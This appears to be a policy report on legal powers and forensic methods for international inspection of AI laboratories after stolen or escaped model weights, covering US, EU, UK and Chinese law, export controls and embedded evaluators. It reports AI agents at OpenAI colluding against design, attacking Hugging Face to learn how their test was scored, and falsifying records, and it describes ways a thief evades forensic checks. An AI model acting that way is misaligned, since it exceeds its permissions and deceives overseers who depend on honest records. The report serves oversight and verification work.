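A challenge inspection is much harder to force on an unwilling owner. The government needs a criminal search warrant, and it must give the judge any evidence of probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the act. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require the requesting state to prove anything, so an inspection could survive a vote in The Hague and still be refused a warrant by a US judge. That refusal might not put the United States in breach of the treaty, because the treaty lets a government take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access.

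If Congress copied this wording for AI, inspectors could rarely enter a laboratory after its model weights were stolen, because the company itself would probably not have broken the act. Congress would do better to require good reason to believe that evidence of the leak is on the premises, a standard the Stanford case permits.

MIRI's draft AI treaty would require access within 24 hours, with no extra time for going to court. A judge can sign a warrant within hours, but only if the government has the evidence ready. If a foreign intelligence service supplied that evidence, it may not want an American judge to read it.

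Once a judge has authorised an inspection, it is illegal to wilfully obstruct or delay it. A warrant for a challenge inspection must specify which areas, documents, equipment and computers the team may examine. It must also name the inspectors and the federal employees who accompany them, so a replacement who joins after the inspection has started may need an amended warrant.

An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team. The law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, so the owner needn't worry that an arms control inspection will lead to a fine for a safety violation such as improperly stored chemicals. AI companies would probably want officials who enforce competition and privacy law to be excluded too.

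Two other provisions would also affect an AI version. A company can sue the US government for damage that the inspectors cause, which makes consenting less risky. The government also may not require companies to give up their constitutional rights as a condition of a federal contract. This protects chemical firms from pressure, but in AI it would block one of the quickest ways to get consent in advance, since the government is an important customer of the leading laboratories.

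A voluntary agreement could serve some of the same purposes. The U.S. Code lets a facility agreement, a set of rules drawn up in advance for one site, replace the standard procedures for chemical inspections. An AI company could accept such an agreement before anything went wrong and settle which rooms, logs and employees a team could see. Its lawyers would have months to negotiate, and inspectors would not have to argue over access while evidence was being lost.

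Britain makes entry simpler. Under its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister can authorise an inspection in writing, and that authorisation gives the named inspectors the treaty's rights of access. If Britain passed a similar law for AI, a minister's written authorisation would be enough for a team to enter Google DeepMind's offices in London.

### When the president can refuse

The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security, even if the OPCW, the owner and a judge have agreed to it. Under the U.S. Code, a refusal should be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the president doesn't have to consult a court or Congress. The convention contains no such exception, and a state can't normally use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. But other countries could pass the same law, and the United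 States would find it hard to object.

The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since January 2009, addresses the problem more openly because the exception is in the text. It excludes inspections that would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places and information connected with them. The US government considers itself entitled to decide what qualifies. Other governments accepted this because the United States already had nuclear weapons and inspections there were largely symbolic.

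A similar exclusion for AI would be far more damaging, because the same laboratory may serve both the public and the armed forces. If a company's best model helped plan military operations, the government could plausibly say that the model's weights, servers and most of its security logs had direct national security significance. A treaty could reduce the damage by limiting the exclusion to particular rooms or files and requiring the government to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

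### What inspectors may not see or take home

The American chemical law also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. Inspectors at a chemical plant need little of this data, because they mainly want to know what the equipment produces. At an AI laboratory, however, nearly everything about an unreleased model is research data, and personnel records may show which employee had a password at the time of a theft. An AI statute with the same exclusions would leave inspectors few useful records to examine.

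The law also prohibits sending samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad for analysis. Foreign governments would find results from American laboratories alone harder to accept than the OPCW's independent analysis after the Salisbury poisoning.

A ban of this kind would do less harm in AI inspections. Inspectors can examine a log without taking it home, and keeping the weights in the country would reduce the risk of a second leak. But they would be working on computers owned by the company or the host government, so they would need a way to check that the software was showing them the real files. They could at least take home a hash of each file.

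### What the European Union can demand

European Union officials have a right to enter some AI companies' premises, but probably not to investigate the theft of a model. The AI Act treats a model, the trained file, separately from an AI system, such as a chatbot built on the model. The Commission has broad powers over models, but they don't include a right to enter a building.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission may demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer of a general-purpose model is complying. It may evaluate the model under *Article 92* if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a serious risk at European level. For the evaluation, it may seek access to the model through technical tools and to the source code. Under *Article 93* it may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to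 restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how far the access can go. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the company's own employees can access. It may require the company to switch off logging that would record what the officials do. It may also appoint independent experts, after reviewing their ties to the company over at least the previous 12 months.

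The mention of hosting infrastructure probably does not give inspectors the right to visit a data centre. Neither this regulation nor Article 92 expressly provides for entering premises or calling the police. European legislators spelled out both powers in another part of the act that summer, and would very likely have done the same here if they had meant to grant them.

Those other rules came with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they let the AI Office enter a company's business premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If the company resists, the national authority must help and can bring in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection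 is necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law, which lets the Commission raid companies it suspects of fixing prices.

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Office could start to use these powers. They cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would appear to qualify, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model. But the duty to protect a powerful model and its physical infrastructure from theft is in the rules on models, which the Commission enforces through Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office could therefore enter OpenAI's Dublin office to ask how ChatGPT works, but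 it might have to investigate a theft of model weights remotely.

The power of entry also covers only premises "located in the Union", so officials could not use it in San Francisco. Even inside the EU, a company may rent space in someone else's data centre, and lawyers could dispute whether that space counts as the company's premises.

The Commission reaches companies abroad through the European market instead. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on that market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, who has to answer the Commission's requests. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). For a company with a turnover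 of €40 billion, 3% is €1.2 billion, and most companies would rather hand over some logs than risk a fine that large.

This leverage works only for models that a company sells in Europe. The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. A developer could argue that the Commission has no authority to investigate a model that was never offered in Europe.

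Under the new rules, the AI Office may order a company to keep all the data and documents the office needs to assess compliance, a power that would be particularly useful in the first hours after a leak. The order would cover AI systems, so it may well cover the logs of a runaway agent. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not simply pass the logs to an international inspectorate. A treaty that created such an inspectorate would need a matching change in European law.

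### What American officials can do now

No federal law gives American officials a general right to inspect an AI laboratory. If the FBI suspects a crime, it can ask a judge for a search warrant. That would work well after a theft by hackers but less well after an accident, because if an AI agent broke into a computer on its own, there may be nobody who intended a crime.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a wider power. It lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property" when necessary to carry out the act, which is mainly about industrial supplies for national defence. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and on how they protected the weights. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try to use the act to send inspectors, but a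 company would still ask for a warrant, and Congress has to keep renewing the act.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gives no official the right to enter a company's facilities. In October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The task force can't compel them to do so, and a report would not give inspectors access.

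California's SB 53 gives state officials no right to enter a laboratory, so they check companies' claims mostly on paper. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while empowering public bodies to check what they claim. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers. The report recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

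New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois's law adds outside audits, which could be more useful to a foreign government because an auditor may be the only person outside the company who has seen how it guards its weights. But the auditor works under American law and a contract with the company, and would need permission to share anything. California and Illinois could not themselves promise an international inspectorate access, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

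### China's powers of entry

China's government would have the least trouble getting its own officials into a laboratory. Under rules from 2018, police carrying out internet security inspections do not need a judge's approval to enter a company's offices and machine rooms, question the person in charge and copy relevant information. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services to the public have also had to explain their training data and algorithms when regulators ask.

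China's internet regulator, police, industry ministry and security services each hold part of this authority. After a leak, an inspectorate would need to know which of them could order the laboratory to cooperate. The foreign ministry, which would presumably receive the inspectorate's request, is not one of them. A national authority for AI would therefore have a practical purpose, but it would need enough rank to give instructions to the other agencies.

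Chinese companies can't hand over the evidence on their own initiative. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without government approval. An international inspectorate may be neither, but few companies would want to risk breaking the law. Separate rules restrict the export of data that the government considers important, and the espionage law covers documents and data that relate to national security. A Chinese engineer who answered a foreign inspector's questions without clear permission would take a serious personal risk.

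China can allow foreign inspections despite these laws when it wants something in return. For more than a decade, it refused to let the American regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, citing national security and state secrets. In December 2020 the United States passed a law that would remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining files and interviewing staff. That December, the board said it had received complete access for the first time.

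The Americans had to go to Hong Kong to see a mainland firm's files, an arrangement that let Chinese officials control what left the mainland. An AI inspectorate might accept a similar arrangement for copies of logs, but it would not get to see the servers.

American officials have also entered Chinese companies to check whether they are using sensitive American goods as they promised. The Commerce Department runs these checks on foreign buyers, and China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. In October 2022 the department announced that it would put a company on a list that makes trade harder if the host government delayed a check for 60 days, and that it might add the company to a much stricter list after another 60. By August 2023, it had taken 27 Chinese entities off the first list because it had verified them. In both cases, China admitted inspectors when its companies would otherwise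 have lost something they valued. A threat to withhold AI chips would be weaker now, since the United States already withholds the best ones.

The table compares the powers that officials have over AI facilities in late 2026.

| Authority | Right to enter a building | Power to get logs, documents or weights | Could a foreign inspector take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, rules on models | None stated | Yes, from any developer that sells in the EU | Possibly, as an independent expert |
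| EU AI Office, rules on certain AI systems | Yes, inside the EU | Yes | Possibly, as an independent expert |
| US federal government | With a criminal warrant, or perhaps under the Defense Production Act | Yes, with a warrant or subpoena | Only if the government or company agrees |
| California | None under SB 53 | Incident reports and published safety plans | No provision for it |
| China's police and regulators | Yes | Yes | Only with government approval |

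### When looking at a file counts as an export

Even after questions about the warrant, the owner and the escort are settled, American export law may still prevent a foreign inspector from looking at the model. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same room. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A conversation can be enough, as can letting the person look at an item if that reveals the technology.

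A team with inspectors from Brazil, India and Kenya might therefore require export licences for three countries before an engineer could explain how the model worked. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the inspectors ask to see. Most access logs contain no sensitive technology, so a company could show them to most foreigners without one. Showing the weights or the training code is more likely to require a licence.

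US policy on whether to control model weights has shifted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. A year later it imposed controls on two individual models, in a way no company had planned for.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the ban included the company's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models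 over security risks*). According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced model.

Anthropic complied but objected. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other companies' public models could do much the same thing. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, so the order shut out foreign officials who already knew the model well. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days without explaining why it had imposed them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

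If such an order arrived during an inspection, it would hamper interviewees as well as inspectors. Many engineers at American AI companies are foreign citizens. They could still describe what they remembered of the night of the leak, but they couldn't open the model to show what happened.

The order would create a different problem for the European Commission, whose officials are foreigners under American law. An American company could face a European fine for withholding weights that its own government had forbidden it to show. The Commission might avoid this by appointing American experts to examine the model in the United States and send it their conclusions, though export law, read strictly, could cover some of those conclusions too.

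### The block on Britain's testers

The second ban of 2026 was imposed without a published order. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a later Bloomberg story, describes this as a policy requiring White House approval first. Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, calls it a request. The difference hardly mattered to the British testers, because a White House request is difficult for an American AI company to ignore.

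Washington lifted the block in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October he announced that the institute would again test models before their release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain is one of America's closest allies, and the institute had a working relationship with the companies. Washington would probably be less accommodating to an inspectorate with Chinese or Russian members on its council.

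A standing exception in American export rules already lets companies share controlled items with the IAEA for its nuclear safeguards and with the OPCW for official inspections, without applying for a licence each time. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for an AI inspectorate in advance, limited to named staff working on the laboratory's own machines.

An exception that lets foreign inspectors see the model would be fragile if it were only a regulation, because the Commerce Department could suspend its own rule at short notice. Commerce would also be an obvious choice to escort AI inspectors, since it already does this at private chemical plants. The same officials could then be responsible for getting a foreign team into the building and for deciding that it may not see the model. Congress could prevent this by putting the exception in the statute that carries out the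 treaty, and by requiring the president to sign any suspension personally and tell the inspectorate the reason.

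## What inspectors do on site and what they can establish

Inspectors who enter an AI facility after a leak would work mostly with its records and the people who can explain them. No international team has yet carried out such an inspection at an AI laboratory, so inspectors would have to borrow methods from computer forensics and from chemical and nuclear inspection.

### What the records can show

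The team's first job is to stop the records from changing. The company copies every relevant log, and both sides receive a hash of each copy. But if a thief edited a log before the inspectors arrived, the copy will include those edits.

Inspectors can look for edited logs by comparing records that different people control. Suppose the company's own log shows no unusual transfer on the night of the theft, but its internet provider recorded a terabyte more than usual leaving the building. One of the two records must be wrong, and a thief inside the company could not easily have changed the provider's. A thief might still avoid detection by sending the model out slowly. A model compressed to 500 gigabytes and sent over 30 days adds about 17 gigabytes a day, which could go unnoticed in the normal traffic of a company with millions of customers.

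The inspectors also need to know who could have opened the weights and who did. The people with permission will probably include contractors and the cloud provider's technicians, and some software accounts may not belong to any one person. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its weights required two people's approval, so its logs should show two names for each access. But a log identifies only the account used, so if somebody stole an engineer's password, the log would show the engineer's name. Door records might show that she was out of the building that night, but that proves little if she often worked from home.

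### Matching a recovered copy

If a copy has appeared online, the inspectors can test whether it came from the laboratory. An identical hash proves that it did. Otherwise, they can calculate the correlation between corresponding weights in the two models. Across a million weights, two unrelated models should have a correlation within about 0.002 of zero. Light retraining changes most weights only slightly, so a stolen copy might still have a correlation above 0.9, which could not happen by chance.

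A thief can make the stolen model's weights harder to compare by shuffling the units inside the neural network. The units have no natural order, so shuffling them does not change the model's answers, but inspectors would have to match them up again before comparing. The test fails if the thief used the stolen model's answers to train a new model, because the new model has its own weights.

The company could also cheat by handing over a different file as the "original". The inspectors should therefore check that the file gives the same answers as the product the company sells, or that it matches a hash the company deposited before the leak. They can do all this on the laboratory's machines and take away only the score, so they never hold the weights.

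AI companies save many versions of a model during training. If inspectors match the leaked model to a version saved on 3 March, they can establish that the leak happened on or after that date, but not who was responsible. If the company had also given that version to three partners, inspectors couldn't tell whose copy had leaked unless the company had put a slightly different hidden mark in each one.

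### Counting chips and questioning staff

Inspectors who suspect that the company is still secretly running an escaped model may want to count its chips. They can compare serial numbers in the racks with purchase records and the manufacturer's sales. A large gap would suggest an undeclared site. But a count would not reveal a theft of weights, which removes no chips. Sixteen chips are enough to run a one-terabyte model, and their absence would be hard to distinguish from ordinary repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days.

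Interviews help most where the records have gaps. An engineer may know why someone switched off a log, or that a colleague had warned about the flaw months earlier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count interviews among the simplest methods available but can't say how well interviews work, because that depends on how well any accomplices lie.

Honest employees may also hold back. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, but many scientists would talk only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. An engineer in California has much less to fear, but she could lose her job and, if she is foreign, her visa. A treaty could let employees choose whether a company lawyer attends, and forbid the company from asking what they said.

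### Why nobody can certify the last copy

Even a perfect inspection of the laboratory could not establish what the thief did with the file afterwards. The logs might show one transfer to one address, and police might seize the computer there. But the thief could have copied the file to a portable drive an hour before the seizure, and neither the laboratory nor the network would have a record of that copy.

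Searching elsewhere and finding nothing makes a second copy less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thief made a second copy, and a worldwide search would find such a copy 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a second copy exists falls to about 29%. The thief's word that he made no other copies adds little, since he would say the same if he had hidden one.

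Chemical weapons are much harder to copy than an AI model, but inspectors have still had difficulty establishing that none remain. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared. Fifteen months later, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The inspectors' finding was correct, but it covered only the declared stocks. After an AI leak, governments should likewise assume that a copy is still in use somewhere, even if inspectors have recovered one.

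### Hiding secrets from the inspectors

A laboratory will not want foreign inspectors to see everything while they look for the leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access, rules that let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state's officials may cover equipment and limit what inspectors test or how many rooms they enter. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

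Most of these techniques have a workable equivalent for AI.

| Chemical technique | AI equivalent | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shroud equipment and remove papers from offices | Blank out code, customer names and the names of unreleased projects | A leak that went through one of the hidden projects |
| Log off computers | Show the screens in read-only form, since logging off would hide the evidence | Files that the company leaves off the screens |
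| Let inspectors pick a set number of buildings or rooms at random | Let them pick servers, accounts or days of logs at random | A single altered file among thousands |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run software that reports only whether a copy matches, or how much data left | Anything nobody thought to ask about |
| Admit only one inspector to the most sensitive places | Let one inspector read the security team's messages | Mistakes that a colleague would have caught |

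Random selection works well for finding violations spread across many rooms of a factory, but it is less useful after a leak because a careful thief may have touched only one machine. Suppose a company has 100 servers and the inspectors choose 20 at random. If someone has altered the logs on five servers, the inspectors have a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one server has altered logs, the chance drops to 20%. The inspectors would do better to choose the servers that held the weights and pick the rest of their sample at random.

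The limit on sampling suits AI much better. A chemical analyst could set the instrument to report only banned substances, and a program could similarly compare two models and print only one number. The inspectors would have to trust the program and the machine running it, so both sides would need to examine them beforehand.

### Reassurance and espionage

Managed access is meant to contain a conflict between verification and military security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare (summarised in Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They argue that a government needs to see enough of a rival's facilities to be sure that the rival is keeping its promises, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other,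 and for some technologies no such level exists.

The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's example of a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. Missile silos are easier to inspect because they don't move and have only one purpose. A cluster of AI chips is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses. It may serve paying customers, scientists and an intelligence agency in the same week.

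An inspection after a leak is especially sensitive because the inspectors have come to study the laboratory's weakness. In confirming how a thief got in, they learn how to break in themselves. China's government would have good reason to worry if an American expert learned this about a laboratory in Hangzhou, particularly since the United States used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

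Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks an agreement should meet a requirement he calls "filterability". It should be technically possible to separate the answer inspectors need from everything else they might learn, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He does not consider it enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see.

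Daley has in mind a treaty on large training runs, but the idea also applies to a theft. The inspectors might ask how many bytes a particular account sent out of the company between midnight and four on 3 March. A program that both sides had examined would read the logs and return one figure, and the company would keep a record of the question. One answer would reveal almost nothing, but a thousand answers, one for every hour of six weeks, could show a rival when the laboratory trains its models and how often it stops. The rules would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their content, and Daley wants designers to test how much information a system reveals when someone questions it repeatedly.

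He admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state. A more practical difficulty is that, after an accident, inspectors often don't know what to ask until they have read a lot of material. They can use a filter to confirm a suspicion about one account, but will rarely find an account that nobody suspected.

Engineers cannot decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither figure came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Negotiators could similarly spend years arguing over whether AI inspectors may open 20 servers or 50.

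### How the drug industry fought inspectors

Companies can also turn a government against inspection. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention the inspectors it lacks. The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to its members' plants but was willing to accept inspections based on a specific suspicion if a council first voted to approve them.

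Drug companies had a stronger case against inspection than most manufacturers. A company may spend years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a competitor could grow that microbe from a few cells taken from a fermenter. AI weights are exposed in the same way, since a copy is as good as the original. Drug companies also feared that a visit alone would make the public suspect them of producing weapons.

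In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The industry was one cause, but Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and over biodefence, which is government research on defending against germ weapons.

American chemical companies, by contrast, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to test its inspection methods. They stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Their association put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable incentive. An AI treaty would probably need one, such as easier access to members' markets for laboratories that accept inspection.

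### Putting inspectors inside for good

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) recommends a bolder approach that would give up most of the secrecy. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work permanently inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read, but not change, the companies' code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use. AI agents would help them search the material.

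Such a team's purpose would be to enforce a slowdown in AI development, but it would also be very well placed to investigate a leak, because it would know the staff and would already have seen the logs from before the theft. AI Frontiers says that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. If so, an inspector might be able to watch a recording of an insider copying the file.

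One objection is that inspections would expose each government's best companies to the other's spies. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets get out anyway. Engineers change jobs and publish papers, companies share breakthroughs with their whole staff, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into the network.

This argument is partly right, and Belfield's judgment that no AI company could expect to stop a disloyal employee supports it. But a spy takes a risk to get only some of the files, and may not know what is missing. A resident inspector could search all of them every day and ask an engineer to explain the difficult parts. The companies evidently believe they still have secrets worth keeping, since they have fought hard over what outside evaluators may publish. The argument is also weaker for the leading country, which would give away more than it received.

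The inspectors' accounts would also create a danger, because anyone who stole an inspector's password could read all the company's files. Hackers already target inspectorates. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

Baker and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They want to check how companies use AI chips without exposing models, data or code, and they propose six layers of verification:

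- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as electricity use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- governments' own intelligence work

The layers of verification are supposed to be largely independent, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. After a leak, the layers may not be independent, because one insider could alter the logs, mislead the interviewers and frighten off a whistleblower.

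Baker and colleagues say that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have done much more work on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University report, also combines several methods and assumes that states will try both to cheat and to steal secrets.

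Both reports are mainly about large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. A thief with 16 chips is far below that scale. Devices that monitor traffic between chips might also miss a file leaving from a storage server. The useful methods for a leak are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which need no new hardware.

### Six days at OpenAI

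The closest thing so far to an inspection after an AI incident took place in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI invited outsiders to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the visits.

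On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions asked which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI chose the period they covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent another incident, all of which a foreign government would want to know about.

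The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for data, and it spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave it about 285 records of individual agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out in its drafts that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back. By the end, the team had about 1,300 records, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. An international team should expect something similar and keep the right to return, since nobody could have known on the first day which records would matter.

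METR found that the agents had communicated even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test they were taking was scored. METR also found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the records it examined, always on a small scale.

To check whether it had been given enough records, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the records for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors could use the same method on a company's logs. Even if they traced all 100 messages, however, up to 3% of the total could easily be missing, or 2,100 messages out of 70,000.

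METR could not rule out that agents had changed some of the evidence before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. It also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. There was too much material to read, so the team relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it can't be sure that their reports were truthful. An inspectorate would need AI tools from a developer other than the one being inspected, ideally tools that both governments had tested.

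OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although a private version of the report had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. An inspectorate with a treaty right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

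### Who decides what evaluators may see

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. The companies and the evaluators have been arguing about the terms ever since. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that within days a coalition of evaluators asked for access to company boards, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Geoffrey Hinton signed the request.

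The evaluators also objected to colleagues who had other business at stake. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, which it pays for the work and already has a joint business group with.

The terms improved in October, when six METR employees received offices, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information has to stay private because criminals or competitors could use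 it.

METR's team isn't allowed to see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged documents. Excluding privileged documents could be serious after a leak, because companies often have their lawyers commission the inquiry into a break-in, partly to keep the results confidential. This doesn't always work. In 2020 an American court made the bank Capital One hand over such a report. A treaty should at least state that logs and other original records don't become privileged because a lawyer asks for them.

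METR published its first results from this arrangement in November, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could see the conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. That may be acceptable for an estimate of progress, but a government deciding whether to accuse another of hiding a theft would need to see more of the evidence.

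OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

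This rule would work poorly in a leak inquiry, where an employee's word may be the only evidence against the company. Inspectors could protect the employee by withholding their name, and could label the statement as unconfirmed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. After a leak, the company could likewise state in writing when the copy left its systems, which version it was, which account took it and that nothing else was taken. The inspectors would then test each claim. This would clearly limit the scope of the inspection, which the company would like, and a false claim would be much harder to explain away than a vague press release.

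### The report and the right to dispute it

Inspectors usually won't be certain of their findings, so a good report would separate what the records show from what people said, and list what the team asked for but didn't get. For example, finding no sign of a second transfer means little if the logs for that week are missing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a timetable that an AI treaty could copy. The team gives the inspected state its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. The state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days and may point out confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff should accept the state's requested changes where they can, but they make the final decision. The finished report is due within 30 days and goes to every member state. It has to assess how much access and cooperation the team received, so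 a government can't hide that it refused access.

The OPCW keeps sensitive details in a confidential appendix. After an AI leak, such an appendix would hold the names of employees who talked and a description of any flaw that other laboratories had not yet fixed. The hash of the stolen file should be public, so that any data centre can search for the file. Companies may still worry about the appendix because, under the convention, the OPCW isn't liable if one of its staff reveals a secret. A special commission can, however, consider a complaint by a member state.

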